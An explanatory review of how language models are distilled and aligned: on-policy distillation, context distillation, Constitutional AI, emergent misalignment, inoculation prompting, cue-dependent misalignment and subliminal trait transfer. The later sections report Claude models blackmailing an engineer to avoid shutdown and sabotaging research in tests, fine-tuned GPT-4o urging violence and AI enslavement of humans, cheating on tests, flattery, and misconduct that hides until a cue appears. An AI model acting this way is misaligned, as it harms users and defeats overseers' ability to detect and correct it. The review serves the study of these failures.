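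In the worst case, the average number of wrong tokens grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. Suppose a student goes wrong at one token in 10,000 and never recovers, so that every later token is wrong. An answer of 100 tokens would then contain 0.5 wrong tokens on average, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 48. If the student recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1. Most students are probably somewhere in between, since reasoning that includes corrections teaches some recovery, though only from the kinds of mistakes the teacher makes.

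*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the usual remedy to DAgger, a 2011 method for training a program to imitate an expert. The program acts for itself, and the expert shows what to do in the situations that result. Agarwal and colleagues did the same with language models. Their students wrote answers, and training moved the students' next-token distributions towards the teacher's at every position. The students had 77 to 800 million parameters and the teacher about 3 billion. Compared with older kinds of distillation, this method improved the students on average 2.1 times as much in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. The summarisation and arithmetic results used forward KL, so the benefit came from training on the student's own text rather than from reversing the divergence.

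### On-policy distillation step by step

Most recent versions use reverse KL. Thinking Machines describes a simple form that needs only a small change to a reinforcement learning program:

1. The student writes an answer, and the program records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher processes the finished text in a single pass, which gives its probability for each of the same tokens.
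3. The program computes a reward for each token $y_t$, the difference between the two log probabilities:

$$r_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.

For the spread student in the table, the rewards for A, B and C are 0.37, 0.40 and −2.80. Their average, weighted by the student's probability for each token, is −0.67, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Raising the average reward therefore lowers the reverse KL.

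Because every token has its own reward, training can target the point where an answer went wrong. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began its misleading lines of reasoning had the worst rewards, while the wrong final answer had almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it. The method also takes fairly little compute, since the small student generates all the text and training can use unfinished answers.

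### Qwen3 and a replication

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using this method for six smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen team first fine-tuned each student on text from larger Qwen models, then had it write its own answers and matched its logits to a larger model's. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the team also tried reinforcement learning as the second step:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | GPU hours |
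|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computation. But the 1,800 hours presumably don't include training the teacher, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. So distillation saves the most computation for a developer that already has a strong model and wants several smaller ones.

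Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with a base model of the same size. Fine-tuning on 400,000 examples of teacher text brought the model's measured score on AIME 2024 to 60 percent, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70 percent. Nobody ran the further fine-tuning needed for a direct comparison, so Thinking Machines extrapolated from its earlier scores and estimated that fine-tuning would need about 2 million examples to reach 70 percent. By that estimate, distillation used 9 times less computation if the teacher's text already exists and 30 times less if the teacher has to write it. The calculation assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the actual teacher had 8 billion, which makes the estimate conservative on this point.

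In another experiment, which didn't depend on extrapolation, Thinking Machines trained a base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps. A student trained on a single mathematics problem also nearly matched the teacher after writing 5,120 answers to it. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is finding a good strategy, whereas the student only has to copy one that has already been found.

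### Combining specialists

By 2026, developers were also using on-policy distillation to combine several specialists in one model. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models trained this way. The loss in *DeepSeek-V4* adds up the reverse KL divergences from its more than ten specialists $\pi_{E_i}$, each with a weight $w_i$:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

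DeepSeek computed each divergence over the whole vocabulary, because computing rewards for only the tokens the student wrote had made training noisy and often unstable. Storing more than 100,000 probabilities for every position and teacher would have taken too much space, so DeepSeek stored each teacher's internal state after its last layer and recalculated the probabilities during training. It also sorted the examples by teacher so that only one teacher's output layer had to be in memory at a time.

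DeepSeek replaced mixed reinforcement learning with distillation because mixed training, like merging weights, often makes a model worse than its specialists. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *MOPD* (multi-teacher on-policy distillation). They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen base model, then trained three copies by reinforcement learning, one each for mathematics, following instructions and fixing software. Their normalised score is 0 at the level of the fine-tuned model and 1 at the level of the specialists. The score also includes two tests that are not in the table.

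| Method | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.5% | 42.7% | 35.8% | 0 |
| Specialist in each subject | 63.7% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | 65.3% | 77.9% | 50.4% | 0.937 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 0.882 |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes | 64.0% | 78.2% | 48.8% | 0.857 |
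| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 63.4% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning, one subject at a time | 61.9% | 77.1% | 47.8% | 0.775 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 59.6% | 53.7% | 39.6% | 0.328 |

The lead over mixed reinforcement learning was small, equivalent to about a point and a half on the mathematics tests, but distillation was more even across subjects, closing 91 to 95 percent of the gap in each. It got close to the specialists with about 25,000 to 30,000 examples each for instructions and software, compared with 150,000 or more for mixed reinforcement learning. These figures leave out the training of the specialists.

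The model fine-tuned on the specialists' text was slightly better than the specialist at following instructions, but it closed only 65 percent of the gap on software tasks. Compounding errors could explain this shortfall, since they should do the most harm in software tasks, which can take up to 50 rounds of actions. However, the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

Ma and colleagues also used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that matched or beat its teachers on five of seven tests. The method lets separate teams train the specialists at the same time, and if one team has to restart, the others can carry on.

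Merging weights can still be a useful first step. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) reports better final results when distillation started from merged specialists instead of the fine-tuned model they all came from. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), which covers reasoning about images as well as text, distillation matched or beat mixed reinforcement learning. But a student that only matches its teachers has little room to surpass them, so the recipe adds reinforcement learning after distillation. Ma and colleagues instead trained new specialists in mathematics and instructions from their combined model and distilled again, which raised the normalised score from 0.937 to 0.986.

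### Teachers too far from the student

A stronger teacher can make the student worse. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and more capable Qwen model, the student finished with a score of 51.6 percent on AIME 2026, lower than before distillation. In a version that used the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4 percent. At the start of training, the student's reverse KL from the large model was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 from its own specialist.

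Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that such failures depend on how similarly the two models reason. They measured how many of the student's most probable tokens were also among the teacher's. In one successful run, this overlap rose from 72 to 91 percent, while in failed runs it hardly changed. For a poorly matched pair, fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers beforehand gave much better results. Some of that gain may come from the additional training, but the result would explain why Qwen's students, which had already trained on their teachers' text, could learn from much larger teachers.

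A teacher that reasons like the student must also have something new to teach. Li and colleagues took the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the student and tried two teachers. The first was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80 percent of the gap to it. The second, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, scored slightly higher than the first but didn't improve the student.

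They then reversed the roles and used the original small model to teach the version improved by reinforcement learning. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained from reinforcement learning. With the 7-billion-parameter model as teacher, the student fell to about the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student had at the start. On-policy distillation moves the student towards the teacher's way of reasoning, whether or not it is better than the student's own.

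### Signals that vanish

Reverse KL also has trouble teaching a student to use tokens it almost never writes. For a student distribution $p$ and a teacher distribution $q$, the gradients for the logit of token $i$ are

$$\text{forward: } p_i - q_i \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p_i\left[\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

Suppose there are only two tokens and the student gives the better one a probability of 0.001, while the teacher gives it 0.9. The forward gradient is about −0.90 and the reverse gradient about −0.009, so reverse KL pushes the student towards the better token about a hundred times more weakly. If the program scores only tokens that the student has written, the better token will also come up only about once in a thousand attempts. The negative reward for the other token shows that it was a poor choice but not what should replace it. This is another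 reason to fine-tune on the teacher's text first, which minimises forward KL and can make such tokens likely enough for later training to use. Some newer methods add the teacher's preferred tokens to the training signal wherever the student's choice scores badly.

It is less clear whether developers need the teacher's full distribution. DeepSeek found that single-token rewards made training unstable, but they worked well in two smaller studies. Ma and colleagues got a normalised score of 0.937 with single-token rewards and 0.909 with the teacher's top 64 tokens. Li and colleagues also found little difference, except that using only the student's most probable token did worse. Both studies used teachers close to the student, and far fewer teachers than DeepSeek did, which may be why the simpler method was stable.

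### Teachers that disagree

A student trained to match several good teachers isn't always good itself. Suppose two teachers with equal weight score the same token. One gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 and "no" 0.02, and the other gives the opposite. The total reverse KL is lowest when the student gives each word a probability of 0.5, which matches neither teacher. Most developers avoid such conflicts by labelling each prompt with a subject and using only the specialist teacher for that subject, but many real requests involve more than one subject.

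Differences in how teachers were trained can also cause problems. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student learned well from a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning, but had much more trouble learning from tool-use and medical specialists trained by supervised fine-tuning. These two specialists may have moved further from the shared starting model. Starting the student from a merged model helped, and led to better results after distillation than fine-tuning the student first.

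### Long answers and teachers with extra information

A teacher's guidance is less reliable late in a long answer, because the student's earlier text may be unfamiliar to the teacher. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over from its student partway through answers of more than 16,000 tokens. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000. By then the teacher had less room to correct mistakes, but it also had to build on much more of the student's reasoning.

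Training showed a similar pattern. Limits of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens per answer produced the best students, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. In the longest runs, the student first became erratic at the end of its answers, then progressively earlier in them. This is a serious limitation for agents, whose work can go on for much longer.

Developers without a stronger model sometimes use the student as its own teacher. They give one copy of the model, the teacher, extra information such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. They then train the other copy, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities without that information. Song and Zheng call the information "privileged", since the finished model won't have it. The method can lastingly improve the student's performance without the extra information, but it carries a risk for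 long reasoning. A teacher that already has the solution can reach the answer without trying an approach, reconsidering it and checking it, so it may give a low probability to the tokens that begin such steps. The student could then learn to skip checks that it still needs.

### Less forgetting

An earlier copy of a model can also make a useful teacher. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on its internal company documents and tested both its knowledge of them and its ability to follow instructions:

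| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data consisted of the original model's own answers, which preserved its conversational abilities better than answers from a larger Qwen model did. No mixture preserved all of the model's ability to follow instructions, and neither did LoRA. For the last row, the original Qwen3-8B was the teacher, and the student wrote answers to ordinary chat prompts. Distillation restored most of what the student had lost without reducing its knowledge of the documents.

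In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, using an earlier copy as the teacher erased the student's new skill. The difference is probably due to the prompts. Li and colleagues used problems from mathematics, the subject in which the student had improved, whereas Thinking Machines used prompts unrelated to the documents.

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on text sampled from the same model, the model got worse at following instructions. Such text should change nothing on average, because the gradient for each logit is $p_i - y_i$, and the average of $y_i$ is $p_i$ when the model draws its tokens from $p$. But any single batch contains only some of the possible answers, so it moves the weights slightly. The remaining text was sampled before that change, so it no longer quite matches the model's probabilities,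 and the errors can build up.

On-policy distillation from the same starting model avoids this drift. At first, the student's probability for every token matches the teacher's, so every reward is exactly zero, not just zero on average. If the student later moves away from the teacher, the rewards push it back. Kaplan and colleagues also used an earlier copy of the model as a teacher to protect known facts, but on fixed training text.

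## Teaching conduct with model-written examples

The extra information given to a teacher can also be a description of how to behave. The teacher writes answers with this description in its prompt, and the student learns to give the same answers without it. Several of the main methods for teaching values by fine-tuning are variations on this idea.

### Training a prompt into the weights

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from Anthropic, introduced the idea as context distillation. At the time, Anthropic got helpful behaviour from a base model by putting a long prompt, with fourteen sample conversations, before each request. The prompt took up part of the limited text that the model could process at once, and it added to the cost of every answer. Fine-tuning on the sample conversations wouldn't have the same effect, because it would teach the model to write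 conversations like them. Context distillation trains the model to respond as if the prompt were there. If $C$ is the guiding text and $X$ is the text that follows it, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(X \mid C)\,\|\,P_\theta(X))$$

The prompted model comes first, so this is the forward KL, and developers can also sample answers with the prompt and fine-tune on them without it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a version that uses token probabilities instead of sampled answers. Anthropic put the prompt before passages of text, half from pre-training data and half from Stack Exchange, and stored a 52-billion-parameter base model's 50 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities. It then trained models of all sizes to match these probabilities without the prompt.

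According to *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), Meta used context distillation for Llama 2, which had trouble keeping to its system prompt over long conversations. But a student model trained this way can at best equal the original model with the prompt, as *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out.

### Revised answers and written policies

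One way past this ceiling is to improve the answers before training on them. Anthropic did this in the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, which it published in 2022:

1. A model drafts an answer to a request that is likely to provoke a harmful one.
2. The model criticises its draft in the light of a principle from a written list, the constitution.
3. It rewrites the draft to deal with the criticism, and may repeat both steps with other principles.
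4. Developers fine-tune a model on the request and the final revision, leaving out the draft, the criticism and the principle.

A stage of reinforcement learning follows, in which a model judges answers by the same kind of principles.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from late 2024, is a method for training reasoning models. A model receives a request and the relevant part of a written safety policy, then writes reasoning that refers to the policy before it answers. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples. The student then trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer without the policy text, so it must learn to recall the rules in its own reasoning as well as apply them. Reinforcement learning again follows.

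### Measured effects at Anthropic

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give unusually detailed figures for this kind of training. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while the tests had them work as agents with tools. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

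| Training data | Tokens | Average rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, written with guiding instructions | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, Claude resisted the temptation to act harmfully in every example, but training on these examples helped little. For the third row, the team generated answers using instructions to think carefully about the model's role and act openly within established rules, then removed the instructions before training, as in context distillation. The answers written with these instructions explained why the harmful action was wrong, whereas the earlier ones often just ignored that action.

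The advice dataset is more surprising, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only comments. Claude first wrote each answer with guiding instructions, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. Guiding instructions alone seem to have been enough when the training scenarios resembled the test, but not when they differed this much.

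Training on scenarios close to the test also makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. In a separate experiment, synthetic document fine-tuning on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The developer ran these tests on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests don't cover.

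The stories are part of what developers call character training, which shapes an assistant's overall personality and apparent values. Some of Anthropic's stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training*. They combined Constitutional AI with text in which the model reflects on itself. They report that this shaped a model's character more effectively than system prompts or direct changes to its internal activity.

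### Insecure code and broad misconduct

If 3 million tokens of advice can improve a model's conduct in unrelated situations, a small set of bad examples might worsen it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe such an effect, first reported in 2025, which they call emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention.

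The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. A GPT-4o judge scored the answers for harm, and a similar judge removed incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The rate for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a newer model, was about 50 percent.

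In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent the answers suggest matters as well as their content.

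They also used context distillation to produce a second harmful dataset. GPT-4o continued number sequences under an instruction to be evil and misaligned, and they removed the instruction before training. The data often contained numbers such as 666, and models trained on it also became misaligned. (Subliminal learning, by contrast, needs no such visible hints.)

Other teams have reproduced the effect widely. Betley and colleagues list studies that produced it by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or examples of reward hacking. Some of the advice datasets led to misalignment rates of up to 40 percent. The effect occurs in chat models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in reasoning models, and after training only a rank-1 LoRA adapter. It also occurs in a base model, so it doesn't depend on earlier safety training. But the rates vary a lot, and a model's answers to the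 eight questions may not predict how much harm it would do in practice.

### Which character would write this?

The leading explanation is that the model fits the data by taking on a general character who would write it. *The persona selection model*, a post from Anthropic, sets this out in detail. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Fine-tuning then acts as evidence about which of them the assistant is. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the probability of a character $c$ becomes

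$$P(c \mid x,y) \propto P(y \mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose a malicious character starts with a probability of 0.001 and is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to write insecure code unasked. One example raises its probability to about 0.05, a second to 0.71 and a third to 0.99. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters are about equally likely to write it, so the malicious character's probability hardly changes. This would explain the result of the teaching control. Real training is slower and messier. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ clearly in their other answers only after about 40 steps.

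A model could learn to be malicious only when it writes code, but it would have to learn an exception, and none of the 6,000 examples shows good conduct elsewhere. According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog summary of research on this point, the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and held up better when researchers disturbed the model. The explanation also covers harmless cases. A model trained to use archaic bird names may answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and give the number of US states as 38.

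Researchers have found traces of such characters inside models. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activity into separate features. A "toxic persona" feature became more active in misaligned models. Strengthening it made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them rarer. In pre-training text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns for evil, flattery and made-up facts. These patterns appear before the model starts to write, and they predict how it will behave. Prompts and training data both shift them, as one would expect if fine-tuning selects a character much as a prompt does.

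*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that this evidence depends on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal states. It compares representations instead, and asks whether the change is surprising given the base model. *The persona selection model* itself concedes that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features created by fine-tuning, so researchers would find them more often.

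The behaviour doesn't look like one consistent character either. Even the misaligned GPT-4o answered acceptably 80 percent of the time, and it did worse when asked to format its answer as code. In the theory, the assistant is a mixture of characters that depends on the context, which would explain this variation. That is plausible, but it is hard to refute if any mixture is allowed in any context.

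### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If insecure code suggests a bad character because nobody requested it, then requesting it in the training prompt should help. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers add a sentence requesting the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leave that sentence out when they use the model.

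In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish.", GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when that instruction was absent. In tests of emergent misalignment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated broad misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow task. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect.

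The gradient of the loss may explain why. Suppose a model normally begins an answer in Spanish with probability 0.001. The gradient's push on the first Spanish token is then 0.999, close to the maximum. If the added sentence raises the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, and the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish. An instruction that makes the trained behavior less likely seems to have the opposite effect. Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to be ruthless before examples of very good conduct, and training on them reduced harmful actions more than training on the examples without the instruction.

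Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on other faults in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on programs that passed the one visible test by cheating. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every example was a cheat. It had presumably learned the format and syntax but not the cheating. The method also reduced flattery in a mathematics task and abuse in replies to Reddit posts.

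Prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. But some prompts worked on the Qwen base model even though none made it cheat before training, and the gradient explanation doesn't easily account for this. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise found that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the requested behaviour.

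The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Developers also have to know in advance what the fault is. In tests by Wichers and colleagues, two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

### Misconduct that depends on a cue

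A more serious problem is that the unwanted behaviour may still be there. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested models that looked safe on the usual eight questions. They then asked the questions again with some feature of the training data added, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string:

| Training | Model | Usual questions | With a cue |
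|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.4% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | not reported | 0.3% |

The teaching control was therefore less clear-cut than it first appeared, at least for GPT-4.1. Mixing in ordinary data is the most worrying case, because harmful examples would nearly always be a small part of a real dataset. Earlier work had suggested that at least three quarters of the examples had to be insecure code to cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment with only 5 percent insecure code when a cue was present. The ordinary examples show the model good behaviour in other contexts, which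 the original dataset did not, so it can learn to behave badly in one context and well in others. Training on ordinary data afterwards worked much better, leaving misalignment at only 0.4 percent. Wang et al. also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour on their tests.

For inoculated models, the inoculation prompt becomes a cue for the trained behavior, and so do prompts that resemble it. In one experiment, the training data gave GPT-4.1 the biographical details of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when the question had the same format as the training data. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this. But when Dubiński and colleagues put that prompt back, the rate was close to 100 percent, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected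 characters often made the model answer as Hitler. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts acted as cues, so the size of the problem depends on the wording.

These experiments used text that the model hadn't written itself. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models, where the model writes its own answers. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false answers to trivia questions and compared the results with training on another model's. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 percent after training on the other model's. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect after training on its own answers. Training on a model's own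 answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not a Qwen model. Including reasoning in the training data reduced the problem too, but didn't remove it.

Later work has studied what makes a prompt act as a cue. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest cues produce internal states close to those the inoculation prompt produces, and that this closeness predicts a cue's strength better than similarity of wording does. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained an invented token for the unwanted behaviour. Prompts with this token still brought out misconduct, often even when they negated the token.

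*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a remedy that reverses context distillation. An inoculated model first answers without the inoculation prompt and is then trained to give the same answers with it.

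## Hidden transfer of traits from teacher to student

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from training data with no visible connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers.

### Owls and number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first described the effect. A later version of their study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their main experiment has four steps:

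1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers with more numbers.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining replies, without the system prompt, and ask this student for its favourite animal.

According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, the student mentioned owls over 60 percent of the time, against a baseline of about 12 percent. The procedure is context distillation, but with prompts that give the teacher no reason to mention owls.

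Cloud and colleagues got similar results with other animals, with trees, and with a misaligned teacher fine-tuned on insecure code. Students of the misaligned teacher picked up its misalignment from number sequences even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations. Traits also passed to students through program code and step-by-step reasoning about math problems. In the reasoning experiment, the researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless-looking reasoning. Students of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

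The filters might have missed some references to the traits, so Cloud and colleagues looked for any that remained. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait from them. None of these methods reliably detected the traits.

Better evidence comes from changing the student. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a Qwen2.5 model. If the numbers contained a message about owls that any model could read, the Qwen student should have learned it too. Transfer between different GPT models also mostly failed. It worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model.

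### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student started from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

A short calculation shows the idea. Suppose both models start at the weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's own training then changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs for a given prompt respond to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, a step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

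$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

The inner product of this change with the teacher's is

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer unless $\Delta$ has no effect on the outputs for this prompt. The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because the student's outputs then depend on its weights in a different way.

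Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and answers number prompts with $0.1a + b$. Weight $a$ also mainly controls what it says about owls. If the teacher's training raised $a$ by 1 and $b$ by 0.5, its answer is 0.6 higher than the student's, and a step of size 1 raises the student's $a$ by 0.06 and its $b$ by 0.6. Training on numbers has then made what the student says about owls slightly more favourable. But if the teacher's training had raised $a$ by 1 and lowered $b$ by 0.5, the same size of step would lower the student's $a$ by 0.04. The student would still move towards the teacher overall, because of the change in $b$. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer, or that the transfer will be large enough to notice.

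The theorem also doesn't fully match the main experiment. It is about a teacher whose weights have changed, but an owl-loving teacher made with a system prompt has the same weights as the student. The theorem applies more directly to fine-tuned teachers, such as the misaligned one.

The same thing happens in very small networks. Cloud and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with three extra outputs that had no labels. They then trained a student with the same initial weights to match only these extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could then classify digits, although its training had included no digits or labels. Hinton and colleagues' student also learned about 3s without any examples of them, but its training had included other digits.

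### How numbers can favour a trait

A reply made up of plain numbers can still be evidence about the model that wrote it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure this with a preference gap. For a reply $r$ to a prompt $p$, and with a single neutral system prompt for comparison, it is

$$G(p,r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{biased}}, p) - \log P(r \mid s_{\text{neutral}}, p)$$

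If the teacher wrote its replies under the biased prompt, the average gap between their log-probabilities under its biased and neutral distributions is the KL divergence of the first from the second, which can't be negative. Numbers from a teacher prompted to favor owls are therefore, on average, slightly more probable under a model that favors owls. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher can lower its loss a little by coming to favor owls too.

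A single reply has very little influence. Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.05 to 0.27 between a reply's gap and how far one update moved the student towards the trait. When they sorted replies into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Group averages are less noisy than single examples, but the result does suggest that the small effects of many replies add up.

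*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier proposals about which tokens transmit the trait. Zur and colleagues suggested token entanglement, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of unrelated tokens such as "087". Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. Leaving these positions out of the loss eliminated the effect, but leaving out entangled tokens did not.

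### A direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, asked what changes inside the student. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to shift its behaviour. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference that the trait's system prompt makes to the internal state $h$:

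$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

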